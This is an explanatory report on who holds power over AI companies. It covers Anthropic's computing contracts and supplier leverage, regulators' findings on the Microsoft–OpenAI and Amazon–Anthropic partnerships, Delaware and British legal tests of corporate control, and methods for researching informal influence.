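By the time it listed, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Its prospectus gives unusually precise terms for the largest contracts. The figures for the three cloud companies come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and Amazon's and Google's stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

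| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Computing contract | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% stake | At least $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | Must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | 14.7% stake | At least $110.0 billion, 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion in 2025 | At least $44.9 billion, 2026–2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
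| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The three cloud companies account for about 31% of the total. Anthropic's minimum payments to them average roughly $34 billion a year over the contracts, half of its revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic owes that money even if it decides to train fewer models. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before the listing, so it could pay for a while, but a long pause in training would be expensive.

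Long contracts also protect Anthropic. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 can't lawfully withdraw that capacity just because it dislikes a board decision. The supplier has the most leverage over what the contract leaves open, such as extra capacity, early access to new chips and the terms of renewal.

SpaceX is different because either side can end the deal at 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, runs a competing AI business and once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". In May 2026 he said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computing power back, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

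Withdrawing computing capacity from Anthropic would hurt SpaceX too. Anthropic provides about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two customers' combined share at more than half. But SpaceX would lose only the difference between Anthropic's rent and what the next tenant would pay. If chips are scarce and another customer is waiting, that difference could be small. SpaceX's threat to withdraw is therefore most credible when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace the capacity.

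Anthropic has tried to make it easier to switch computing suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software, which took years to build, that moves work between chips from four makers and across cloud companies. Anthropic has also begun leasing data center capacity through partners instead of the big cloud companies, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that customers already want more computing power than Anthropic has, and the software is of little use if other suppliers have no spare capacity.

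### How a shareholder without votes can have leverage

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote, so they score zero on the voting power indices. Their ownership is also limited. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. Amazon could own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, which are loans that can become shares, but it chose to keep its ownership cap. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts that cap at 12%. Amazon's stake is larger than that, so the contract may count shares differently.

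Both companies can still influence Anthropic through money they have not yet paid. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, but $30 billion of it depends on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, and that Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contract.

The chip designer Broadcom has a similar arrangement. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest instead of cash rent for chips. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. At that price, $1,000 of notes would convert into about $1,176 worth of shares.

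These terms affect safety decisions even if nobody at Google or Broadcom mentions safety. If the trust's directors held back a dangerous model and the lost sales pushed revenue below a target, Anthropic would lose funding or pay more for it. The directors could still vote to hold the model back, but executives would have a much stronger argument against doing so. The strength of that argument would depend on how close revenue is to the hidden targets.

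Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google to reach many of its customers. They handled 47% of its sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might affect how much computing power they gave it and how hard they sold its products.

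The cloud and chip companies that supply Anthropic have reasons to keep it healthy, and they compete with one another for its business. capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the orders awaiting delivery at Amazon's cloud business. Broadcom has guaranteed part of another Anthropic chip lease and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying.

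Mutual dependence constrains both sides, however. In a 2005 paper on mergers among American public companies, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski found that mergers were more common between industries that depended heavily on each other and less common where the dependence was lopsided, perhaps because the stronger side had little reason to give up its advantage. AI companies and their suppliers have mostly not merged, but they have tied themselves together with shares, loans and contracts, some lasting 20 years.

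### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Most such contracts are private. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents for a market study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC can demand documents for such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

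The staff report of January 2025 found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and rights to a share of revenue, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (Investing.com, 2025) quotes the report as finding that they also had "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees. A consultation right typically obliges a company to talk to its partner before taking certain steps, and an exclusivity right limits whom else it may buy from or sell through. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

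FTC staff thought the partnerships could harm competition by making computing power and engineers harder for other companies to get, making it costly for the developers to change suppliers, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, warned of "lock-in".

Because the staff worked from internal documents, the study is strong evidence that a minority investor can hold rights that don't appear in any share register. But the public version is redacted, and the contracts have changed since. Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights, and Anthropic signed most of its current commitments in 2026. A researcher should therefore treat the study as a list of clauses to look for.

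### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

A laboratory inside a larger company depends on one owner for almost everything. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind informed its staff in April 2021.

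DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google owned the laboratory and its inventions. In 2019 DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet waived about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt to it. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the computers, the research or the brand. By contrast, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 worked because it gave them somewhere to continue their work together.

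The founders also obtained promises from Google when they sold DeepMind. Time reported in August 2024 that one was never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025, Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. An owner's promise is weak protection if nobody outside the company can enforce it.

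Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined unit's head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can decide who sits on that board if they vote together. Internal councils review the risks of new models, but no trust or nonprofit can overrule Pichai, so Hassabis's influence depends on his value to Google and on how many colleagues would leave with him.

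### The argument that the charters guard against the wrong people

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when the main pressure came from elsewhere. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe how publicly traded companies lose their social commitments. A bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to drop the commitments. Each small shareholder knows one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments may sell. Directors see this danger and drop the commitments before a bidder can.

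The Harvard article points out that the usual defense, taking power away from shareholders, does little about employees and suppliers who own shares. It calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as investors do, and can also cripple the company by withdrawing.

Owning shares changes which risks employees prefer. Suppose a strategy has an even chance of tripling a company's value or destroying it. An employee with $1 million in shares might support it, because those shares would be worth $1.5 million on average. An employee with only a salary would gain little if it succeeded and lose the job if it failed. Startups create this difference among their staff because they have little cash and pay people with scarce skills in shares instead.

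OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023. A share sale completed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the shares at nothing. The article infers that the staff acted to protect their money, though it describes its account of events as speculative. At least one person who signed the staff letter gave a different reason under oath.

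One remedy it considers is giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But safety is hard to measure, and share awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take longer to appear. Another is raising money through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises, but few investors would buy them.

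### When a company says no

If the argument is right, a company should rarely refuse money that its staff and suppliers want it to take. Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the best-known recent test. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Particle News, the Pentagon ended its contracts with the company and labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two separate supply-chain laws, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

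Anthropic's charter may have helped it refuse, but the company could also afford to. The contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent it all in one year, that would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The larger danger was that the label would scare off other customers who worked with the government, but annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the start of June. The military could also replace Anthropic, since OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

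Anthropic relaxed its position on Gulf investors when it needed far more capital. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the stake that the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling, citing national security. Other buyers were available. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. Amodei acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its next funding round.

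OpenAI has successfully resisted Microsoft, its largest outside investor. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and an internal memo in April 2026 described the original terms with Microsoft as a constraint on reaching business customers. Microsoft then agreed to change the terms. But OpenAI used its bargaining power to sell more, as the Harvard article predicts.

Staff sometimes object to how their company earns its money, even when they own shares in it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, many of whom owned Google shares, signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was tiny compared with its revenue.

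The Harvard article is persuasive about who has leverage, but less so about how they will use it. A company loses little by refusing a small customer, so neither the Pentagon dispute nor Project Maven shows what a company would do if safety required it to defy an essential supplier. Anthropic would face a harder test if delaying a model that Amazon and Google badly wanted to sell meant losing some of Google's conditional money.

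Customers have less leverage over Anthropic than they did in 2025, when two of them each provided 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, though the five largest together still provided about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

### Whether AI will weaken the staff

Employees are powerful because AI companies cannot operate without them. If AI systems can do their work, leaders will have less reason to fear a walkout. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that this would remove an old check on power, since leaders have always needed other people's cooperation.

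Suppose AI can do a share *a* of a company's work without people, and a share *s* of the staff stay after a walkout. If staff can do each other's work, the company can maintain its original output only if *s* is at least 1 − *a*. In November 2023, about 9% of OpenAI's staff had not signed the letter. If everyone who signed had left, AI would have had to do 91% of the work to maintain output. If AI could have done only 50%, the company could have produced 0.09 ÷ 0.5 = 18% of its original output.

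Even that overstates the company's safety, because its rivals would have the same AI and all their staff. With half the work automated, a fully staffed rival could produce twice the original output, leaving the company at 9% of its rival's level, the same as with no automation. A walkout remains devastating for a company that must keep up with competitors, as long as the amount of human work limits what everyone can produce.

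Some evidence suggests that staff are becoming less of a limit on what AI companies can produce. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite Daniela Amodei's view that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's top software engineers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.9 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. It has also said that it consistently lacks enough computing power to meet demand. If a shortage of chips limits output more than a shortage of staff, losing some employees does less harm to output, and power shifts towards chip suppliers and the executives who allocate computing time.

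Other evidence suggests that skilled staff still matter a lot. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported using Claude for about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. The models have improved greatly since, so that share is probably higher now. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company would be unlikely to offer that much to people it expected to replace with AI soon, unless it thought a short lead over competitors was worth the money.

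These findings are compatible if automation affects people unequally. A few researchers who decide what thousands of AI agents should try may become more valuable, because each of their choices directs more computing power. Engineers whose work the agents can do may lose influence. OpenAI's staff had leverage in 2023 because almost all of them acted together. Unequal effects would weaken that kind of leverage, because executives could offer a few people enough to stay and let the others go.

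Anthropic's employees have votes through their Class E shares even if they are easy to replace. But Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. If they also lose them when they are dismissed, automation could leave fewer employees with votes and let executives choose which ones remain.

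## How courts and regulators test for actual control

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide who controls a company. They can make people hand over documents and testify, so their findings may include evidence that no outside researcher could collect. But each legal test has its own purpose, such as protecting small shareholders or reviewing mergers, and somebody who counts as a controller under one test may not under another.

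The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* normally puts directors in charge of a company, but American judges have looked beyond formal authority for more than a century. In 1912 the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled its rival Southern Pacific with 46% of the stock. In cases from 1937 and 1939 described by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the court refused to rule out control by shareholders with less than a third of the votes. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025), a law journal article, also cites a 1957 decision that the chemical company DuPont could control General Motors with a 23% stake.

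### When a minority shareholder counts as a controller

In Delaware, the question of control usually comes up when a company makes a deal with its largest shareholder. Judges normally leave business decisions to the directors, but directors may not dare to refuse a shareholder who controls the company. If the shareholder has control, judges start from a much stricter standard called entire fairness, under which the defendants have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The finding on control can therefore decide the case.

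A shareholder with most of the votes automatically counts as a controller. Before 2025, a minority shareholder counted only if they actually exercised control, over the company in general or over the deal in dispute. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), for example, Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems and counted as a controller because Lynch's other directors had given way to it.

Judges disagreed about how much to consider besides shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* divides two decades of Delaware rulings into a functional school and a formal school. Functional judges considered every source of influence over what the company did, and could find control at fairly low levels of voting power. Formal judges focused on who controlled the board, gave little weight to anything except shares, and in practice wanted at least a third of the votes.

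### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

Tesla's shareholders sued twice over Musk's influence, first over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk chaired. In the 2018 ruling *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, Judge Slights considered whether the shareholders had plausibly alleged that Musk controlled Tesla with about 22% of its stock, and let the case go ahead. At trial, the court assumed that Musk controlled Tesla, without deciding the point, and found the purchase fair, according to a summary of the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*.

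The second dispute was about a 2018 pay plan. It offered Musk options on 12 blocks of shares, each equal to 1% of the company, if Tesla met a series of targets for its market value and its revenue or profits. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the typical plan at similar companies. Musk and his brother Kimbal stayed out of the board's vote, and all six directors who voted approved the plan. Other shareholders also approved it, with 73% of their voted shares in favor.

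Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, ruled in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (2024) that Musk had controlled Tesla "at least as to this transaction". She relied on several kinds of evidence from a five-day trial with 1,704 exhibits.

Musk held 21.9% of the shares and was also Tesla's chief executive, chairman and celebrated founder. He had close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. The chair of the pay committee had known him for 15 years, and another member regularly went on vacation with his family. Tesla's top lawyer, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

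The way the directors set Musk's pay mattered most. Musk proposed the size and structure of the pay plan, and the directors worked from his terms until he lowered the request himself six months later. He changed the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan. The directors did not compare the plan with pay at other companies, which would have shown how unusual it was. The committee's chair testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things".

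McCormick treated that cooperation as a sign of control. But the directors may have honestly thought Musk was worth the money, as most of the other shareholders apparently did. McCormick's best answer was that the directors never asked whether Tesla needed to pay so much to keep him. Musk had made clear that he did not intend to leave, and his existing shares would gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla's market value rose. Directors bargaining for the company would normally have raised these points.

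Musk's side also objected that controlling one deal is not the same as controlling a company. That is a reasonable objection to calling him Tesla's controller in general, but McCormick ruled more narrowly, in effect applying Dahl's method to a single decision.

The shareholders' vote could have shifted the burden of proof to the shareholder who sued. McCormick found that it did not, because Tesla had wrongly described important directors as independent and left out details of the process. The defendants failed to prove that the plan was fair, so she canceled it.

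### What the appeal decided

Tesla then asked shareholders to approve the plan again, this time with McCormick's opinion attached. The holders of most of the shares not owned by interested parties voted for it, but she refused to change her decision. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Musk had met all the plan's targets by then, and the judges did not think it fair to leave him unpaid for six years of work. They awarded the shareholder who had sued only nominal damages, which *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, by Bell, Kristy and Grasso, puts at $1.

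News of Musk's victory could easily give the impression that the judges also rejected the finding on control. They did not rule on it. As Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* explains, the judges saw three possible grounds for reversing the decision:

- Musk was not a controller, so the strict fairness standard did not apply.
- Shareholders had validly approved the plan in the second vote.
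- Cancellation was the wrong remedy.

The justices disagreed about liability and decided the appeal on remedy because that question was narrower. McCormick's finding on control therefore remains one respected judge's assessment of a detailed record, and no higher court has endorsed it.

### Delaware's one-third threshold

After McCormick's ruling, Musk called for Tesla to move its legal home to Texas, and it did. Potter Anderson, the law firm that later defended Delaware's new statute in court, writes that concern about companies leaving was part of the background to the change. The statute, known as SB 21, took effect in March 2025 and defines a controlling stockholder for the first time. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), a person qualifies, together with any affiliates and associates, in one of three ways:

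1. **Majority of votes.** The person owns or controls most of the votes for electing directors, or for electing those directors who together have a majority on the board.
2. **Right to choose the board.** The person has equivalent power under a contract or some other arrangement.
3. **One-third plus management.** The person has at least a third of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority, and the combination amounts to the power of a majority owner.

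People who act together can also qualify as a "control group" if they have an agreement or understanding, as Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

Under the last route, holding a third of the votes is necessary but not enough. An outside investor with 40% and no part in running the company would not qualify that way, but a chief executive with 34% might if nobody else could effectively oppose them.

Musk's 21.9% stake would have fallen well short of the statute's threshold. Even if he had exercised every option in the disputed plan, he would have owned at most 28.3%. He would not have been a controller under the statute's definition, despite the same friendships, timetable and lack of negotiation. The OpenAI Foundation probably is a controller, although it owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's business, because it has the right to appoint the directors.

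The statute also made it easier for controllers to protect their deals. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, from disinterested minority shareholders, or both. If companies follow the right procedure, courts cannot undo the deal or award damages over the conflict of interest.

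Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged Delaware's SB 21 after the company bought assets for $117 million in a deal with its controlling stockholder. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the court's powers and eliminated shareholders' existing claims. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The statute also covers deals made before it passed, except those already being challenged in court by February 17, 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*.

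The ruling settled whether the statute was valid but left its reach in dispute. Some law professors argue that a person who falls outside the statute's definition can still be a controller under the older case law, and that such a person can't use the statute's new protections. The Harvard forum article calls this claim "jaw-dropping". If the professors are right, a shareholder like Musk in 2018 could still face a case like the one McCormick decided. Otherwise, Delaware courts will make far fewer detailed findings about influential people with modest stakes.

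### Three levels of control in British merger law

British merger law is meant to stop businesses from combining in ways that harm competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) therefore looks at whether one business can affect another's commercial policy, meaning its strategy and its behavior in the market. It recognizes three levels of control.

| Level | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
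| Material influence | Affect the company's policy, for example by blocking proposals |
| De facto control | Determine the company's policy without a controlling interest |
| Controlling interest | Control the company legally, normally with more than half the votes |

Under the CMA's guidance, a stake above 25% is normally enough for material influence, and smaller stakes can be enough too. To assess influence, the CMA considers votes at shareholder meetings, seats on the board, loans, and dependence on a supplier or customer. No fixed line separates material influence from de facto control. An investor who can veto a new product has influence over policy, while one who can decide which products the company makes has control.

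Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that the CMA can review a deal only if it brings a business under one of these forms of control for the first time or moves the holder to a higher level. The companies must also be large enough in the UK, and the time limit is usually four months after the deal is completed or becomes public.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return to the company. It formally opened the case on March 4, 2025, and reached a decision the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

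Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) didn't investigate then, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to investigate that influence. The CMA could only consider whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control. In its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA drew on both companies' internal documents as well as their contracts.

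| Source of power | Evidence of Microsoft's influence | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | More than $13 billion invested, and regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers | No seat on the board, and OpenAI raised money from others in 2024 |
| Computing power | Years as OpenAI's exclusive supplier, which let it put significant pressure on the company | From January 2025, OpenAI could get some capacity elsewhere |
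| Technology and sales | An exclusive license, and influence over some of OpenAI's commercial plans | OpenAI launched a product aimed at Microsoft's own business customers |

The companies' accounts changed during the inquiry. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. By then OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft, so it had reason to emphasize a dependence it had earlier had reason to play down. The CMA checked such statements against internal messages from the time, which are better evidence.

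In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a software company whose product competed with Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text doesn't establish that Microsoft blocked it. OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple, but Microsoft seems to have been content with that, so the agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI could defy its investor.

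The CMA also reconstructed the November 2023 crisis and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership. Afterwards, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other executives, and had little direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to hire him and his colleagues, but executives and staff had organized the petition themselves. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board through Altman, and its views were not decisive.

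Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. If it had appointed one, it would have had a vote, or at least a warning, when the board met to dismiss Altman.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It gave particular weight to cases where OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests, such as by finding new investors and other sources of computing power. This reasoning is sound because someone who controls a company should be able to stop it from doing things they oppose.

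But several of those cases came after the inquiry had begun, when both companies knew the CMA was investigating. Microsoft gave up its right to send an observer to board meetings in July 2024 and loosened its hold on computing power in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The CMA said these changes particularly influenced its conclusion. The decision is therefore good evidence about March 2025 but weaker evidence about 2023. The CMA also removed many passages at the companies' request, including most examples of how Microsoft applied pressure, so outsiders can't judge how close the case was.

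National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that campaigners criticized the outcome. The CMA found only that it had no power to review the partnership, and it warned that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

### Shadow directors and the public register

British company law has a separate test for people who direct a board without sitting on it. Under the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Professional advice does not count. The rule is meant to stop people from avoiding a director's legal duties by staying off the board. The usual evidence is emails and minutes showing that the directors regularly did what the person told them. If OpenAI had been a British company, Microsoft would probably not have become a shadow director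 when the board backed down in November 2023, because the test requires a pattern and this was a single episode.

British companies must also report their "people with significant control" to a free public register. The main grounds are holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, and otherwise having significant influence or control. The register is a quick way to start researching a British AI startup. It is less useful for the British subsidiary of an American company, since the entry may name only the parent. Companies can also overlook or leave out informal influence more easily than the other grounds.

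### Anthropic under two American tests

Anthropic's trust and Founder LLC may both be controllers in Delaware, because nothing in the statute's definition limits a company to one.

The trust has the simpler case. Its shares elect four of the seven directors, so it seems to have most of the votes for a majority of the board.

Whether Founder LLC counts as a controller depends on how a court reads the words about voting for directors. It has 50.1% of the votes in ordinary elections, which favors counting it. But those elections fill only three of the seven seats, and a judge might decide that a controller has to be able to choose most of the board. The founders have enough votes for the one-third route and run the company, but someone suing them would still have to show that their power matched a majority owner's, even though the trust elects most of the directors.

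The fourth trust seat complicates both cases if, as the Associated Press reported, filling it requires approval from a nominating committee that the founders probably control. Neither the trust nor the founders could then choose a majority of the board without the other. The trust might still be a controller because only its shares vote for the seat, so Delaware law could recognize both as controlling stockholders.

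The classification would matter mainly if the trust or the founders made a deal with Anthropic. If Anthropic bought a startup owned by one of the founders, a shareholder who thought the price was too high could argue that Founder LLC's control had tainted the directors' approval. Anthropic would then want to have followed the statute's approval procedure. Such conflicts should be much rarer for the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company.

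Nasdaq applies a cruder test. It treats a listed company as a "controlled company" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent control over executive pay and board nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. The exchange assumes that a majority holder can protect its own interests, and investors can decide whether to buy shares on those terms.

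Anthropic declared on the cover of its registration statement that it is a controlled company, but did not name the controller there. The controller could be Founder LLC, judging by votes in general elections, or the trust, judging by board seats. Anthropic can use the controlled-company exemption in either case, so it doesn't need to settle which one it is. If the founders control the nominating committee, they are probably relying on this exemption, because Nasdaq would otherwise require independent directors to choose or recommend the nominees.

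### Why "no control" can mean great influence

McCormick found that Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla and dominated negotiations over his own pay. Whether a chief executive in that position controls the company depends on which court or regulator is deciding.

| Test | Is he a controller? | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware case law, as McCormick applied it | Yes, for the pay deal | Who must prove that the deal was fair |
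| Delaware's 2025 definition | No, he has less than a third of the votes | The procedure for protecting a deal |
| British merger law | He probably has material influence, and may have de facto control | Whether the CMA can review how he got it |
| British public register | Not through his shares, but possibly through his influence | Whether his name appears on the register |
| Nasdaq's controlled company rule | No, he has less than half the votes | Whether the company can skip some independence rules |

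These answers are compatible. Legislators choose a threshold partly for convenience, since companies want to know in advance which rules apply to them. With a fixed number such as one-third, they can, but it misses some people who get their way with less. A flexible test like the CMA's can catch those people, though the CMA took 15 months to apply it to Microsoft.

Because a shareholder who sues has to prove that someone controls the company, a court can reject the claim despite finding good evidence of influence. A researcher should therefore read the findings of fact, and treat the verdict only as a decision on whether the evidence met the legal standard. McCormick's account of how Tesla's directors negotiated is as informative now as it was before Delaware changed its definition of control.

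Some cases end before anyone examines influence. In September 2024 the CMA decided it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

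## Evidence from insiders and outside observers

Most researchers can't demand emails as a court can, and informal influence leaves few documents anyway. The people who know about that influence usually work at the company. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, points out that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders found out. A researcher therefore has to question insiders, watch them at work, or rely on someone the company has let in.

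### Asking who has to agree

Interviews work better when they ask about one recent decision, such as the last model launch, than when they ask who has power at the company. Asking who has power mostly collects reputations, as Hunter's study of Atlanta did. Useful questions about a launch include who had to agree before it went ahead, who could have stopped it, and what the interviewee changed beforehand because they expected somebody to object. The last question is the best way to detect anticipated reactions.

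The researcher should interview several people separately and ask them the same questions about a decision, including some who argued against it. Their answers may conflict. If engineers believe the chief executive approved a launch and the chief executive believes the safety team did, perhaps nobody made the decision.

A survey can put such questions to many more people, but a small sample gives an imprecise result. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees answer and six think the safety team could stop a launch. The true share among all staff could plausibly be from 15% to just over half. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found weaknesses in a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess how far AI could automate its research. METR's concerns included the number of people asked, how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and how Anthropic framed them.

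A larger survey sample would not help much if most employees have never seen a launch decision. The dozen people who took part know more than the other 5,000 employees, but a survey of so few people is hard to keep anonymous. Interviews are usually better for finding out who decided, and surveys for finding out whether staff feel able to object.

### Mapping who consults whom

To make a network map, a researcher asks each person whom they consulted before they last made an important decision, then draws an arrow from that person to everyone they name. One common measure is the number of arrows pointing at a person. Another, called betweenness, is how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others.

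If two safety researchers and a product manager all consult the chief of staff, who consults the chief executive, three arrows point at the chief of staff and only one at the chief executive. The chief of staff lies on all three routes from the others to the chief executive, which gives them a betweenness of three, while the chief executive has zero. The chief of staff looks like the most important person in the company by both measures.

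The chief of staff may have power if they decide which concerns the chief executive hears, or they may simply pass everything on. The map doesn't show which, so the researcher also has to ask what happened to particular requests.

Knowing who goes to whom for advice may itself be a source of power. In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), David Krackhardt asked the staff of a small technology company whom they went to for advice and whom they thought their colleagues went to. Colleagues gave higher power ratings to people who had an accurate picture of the advice network, even after allowing for their rank and their own place in it. Knowing who was friends with whom made no such difference. A researcher could use an AI company's internal messages to map a much larger network without a survey, but frequent messages may only mean that two people are working on the same project.

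### Power measured from public records

Outsiders who can't interview anyone can look for traces of power in public records. Sydney Finkelstein's 1991 working paper *Power in Top Management Teams*, which became a widely used journal article in 1992, starts from the observation that large companies have many officers but a smaller inner circle sets policy. It divides managers' power into four dimensions and uses several measures for each.

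| Dimension | Where the power comes from | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Rank | Share of managers with higher titles, pay compared with colleagues, number of titles |
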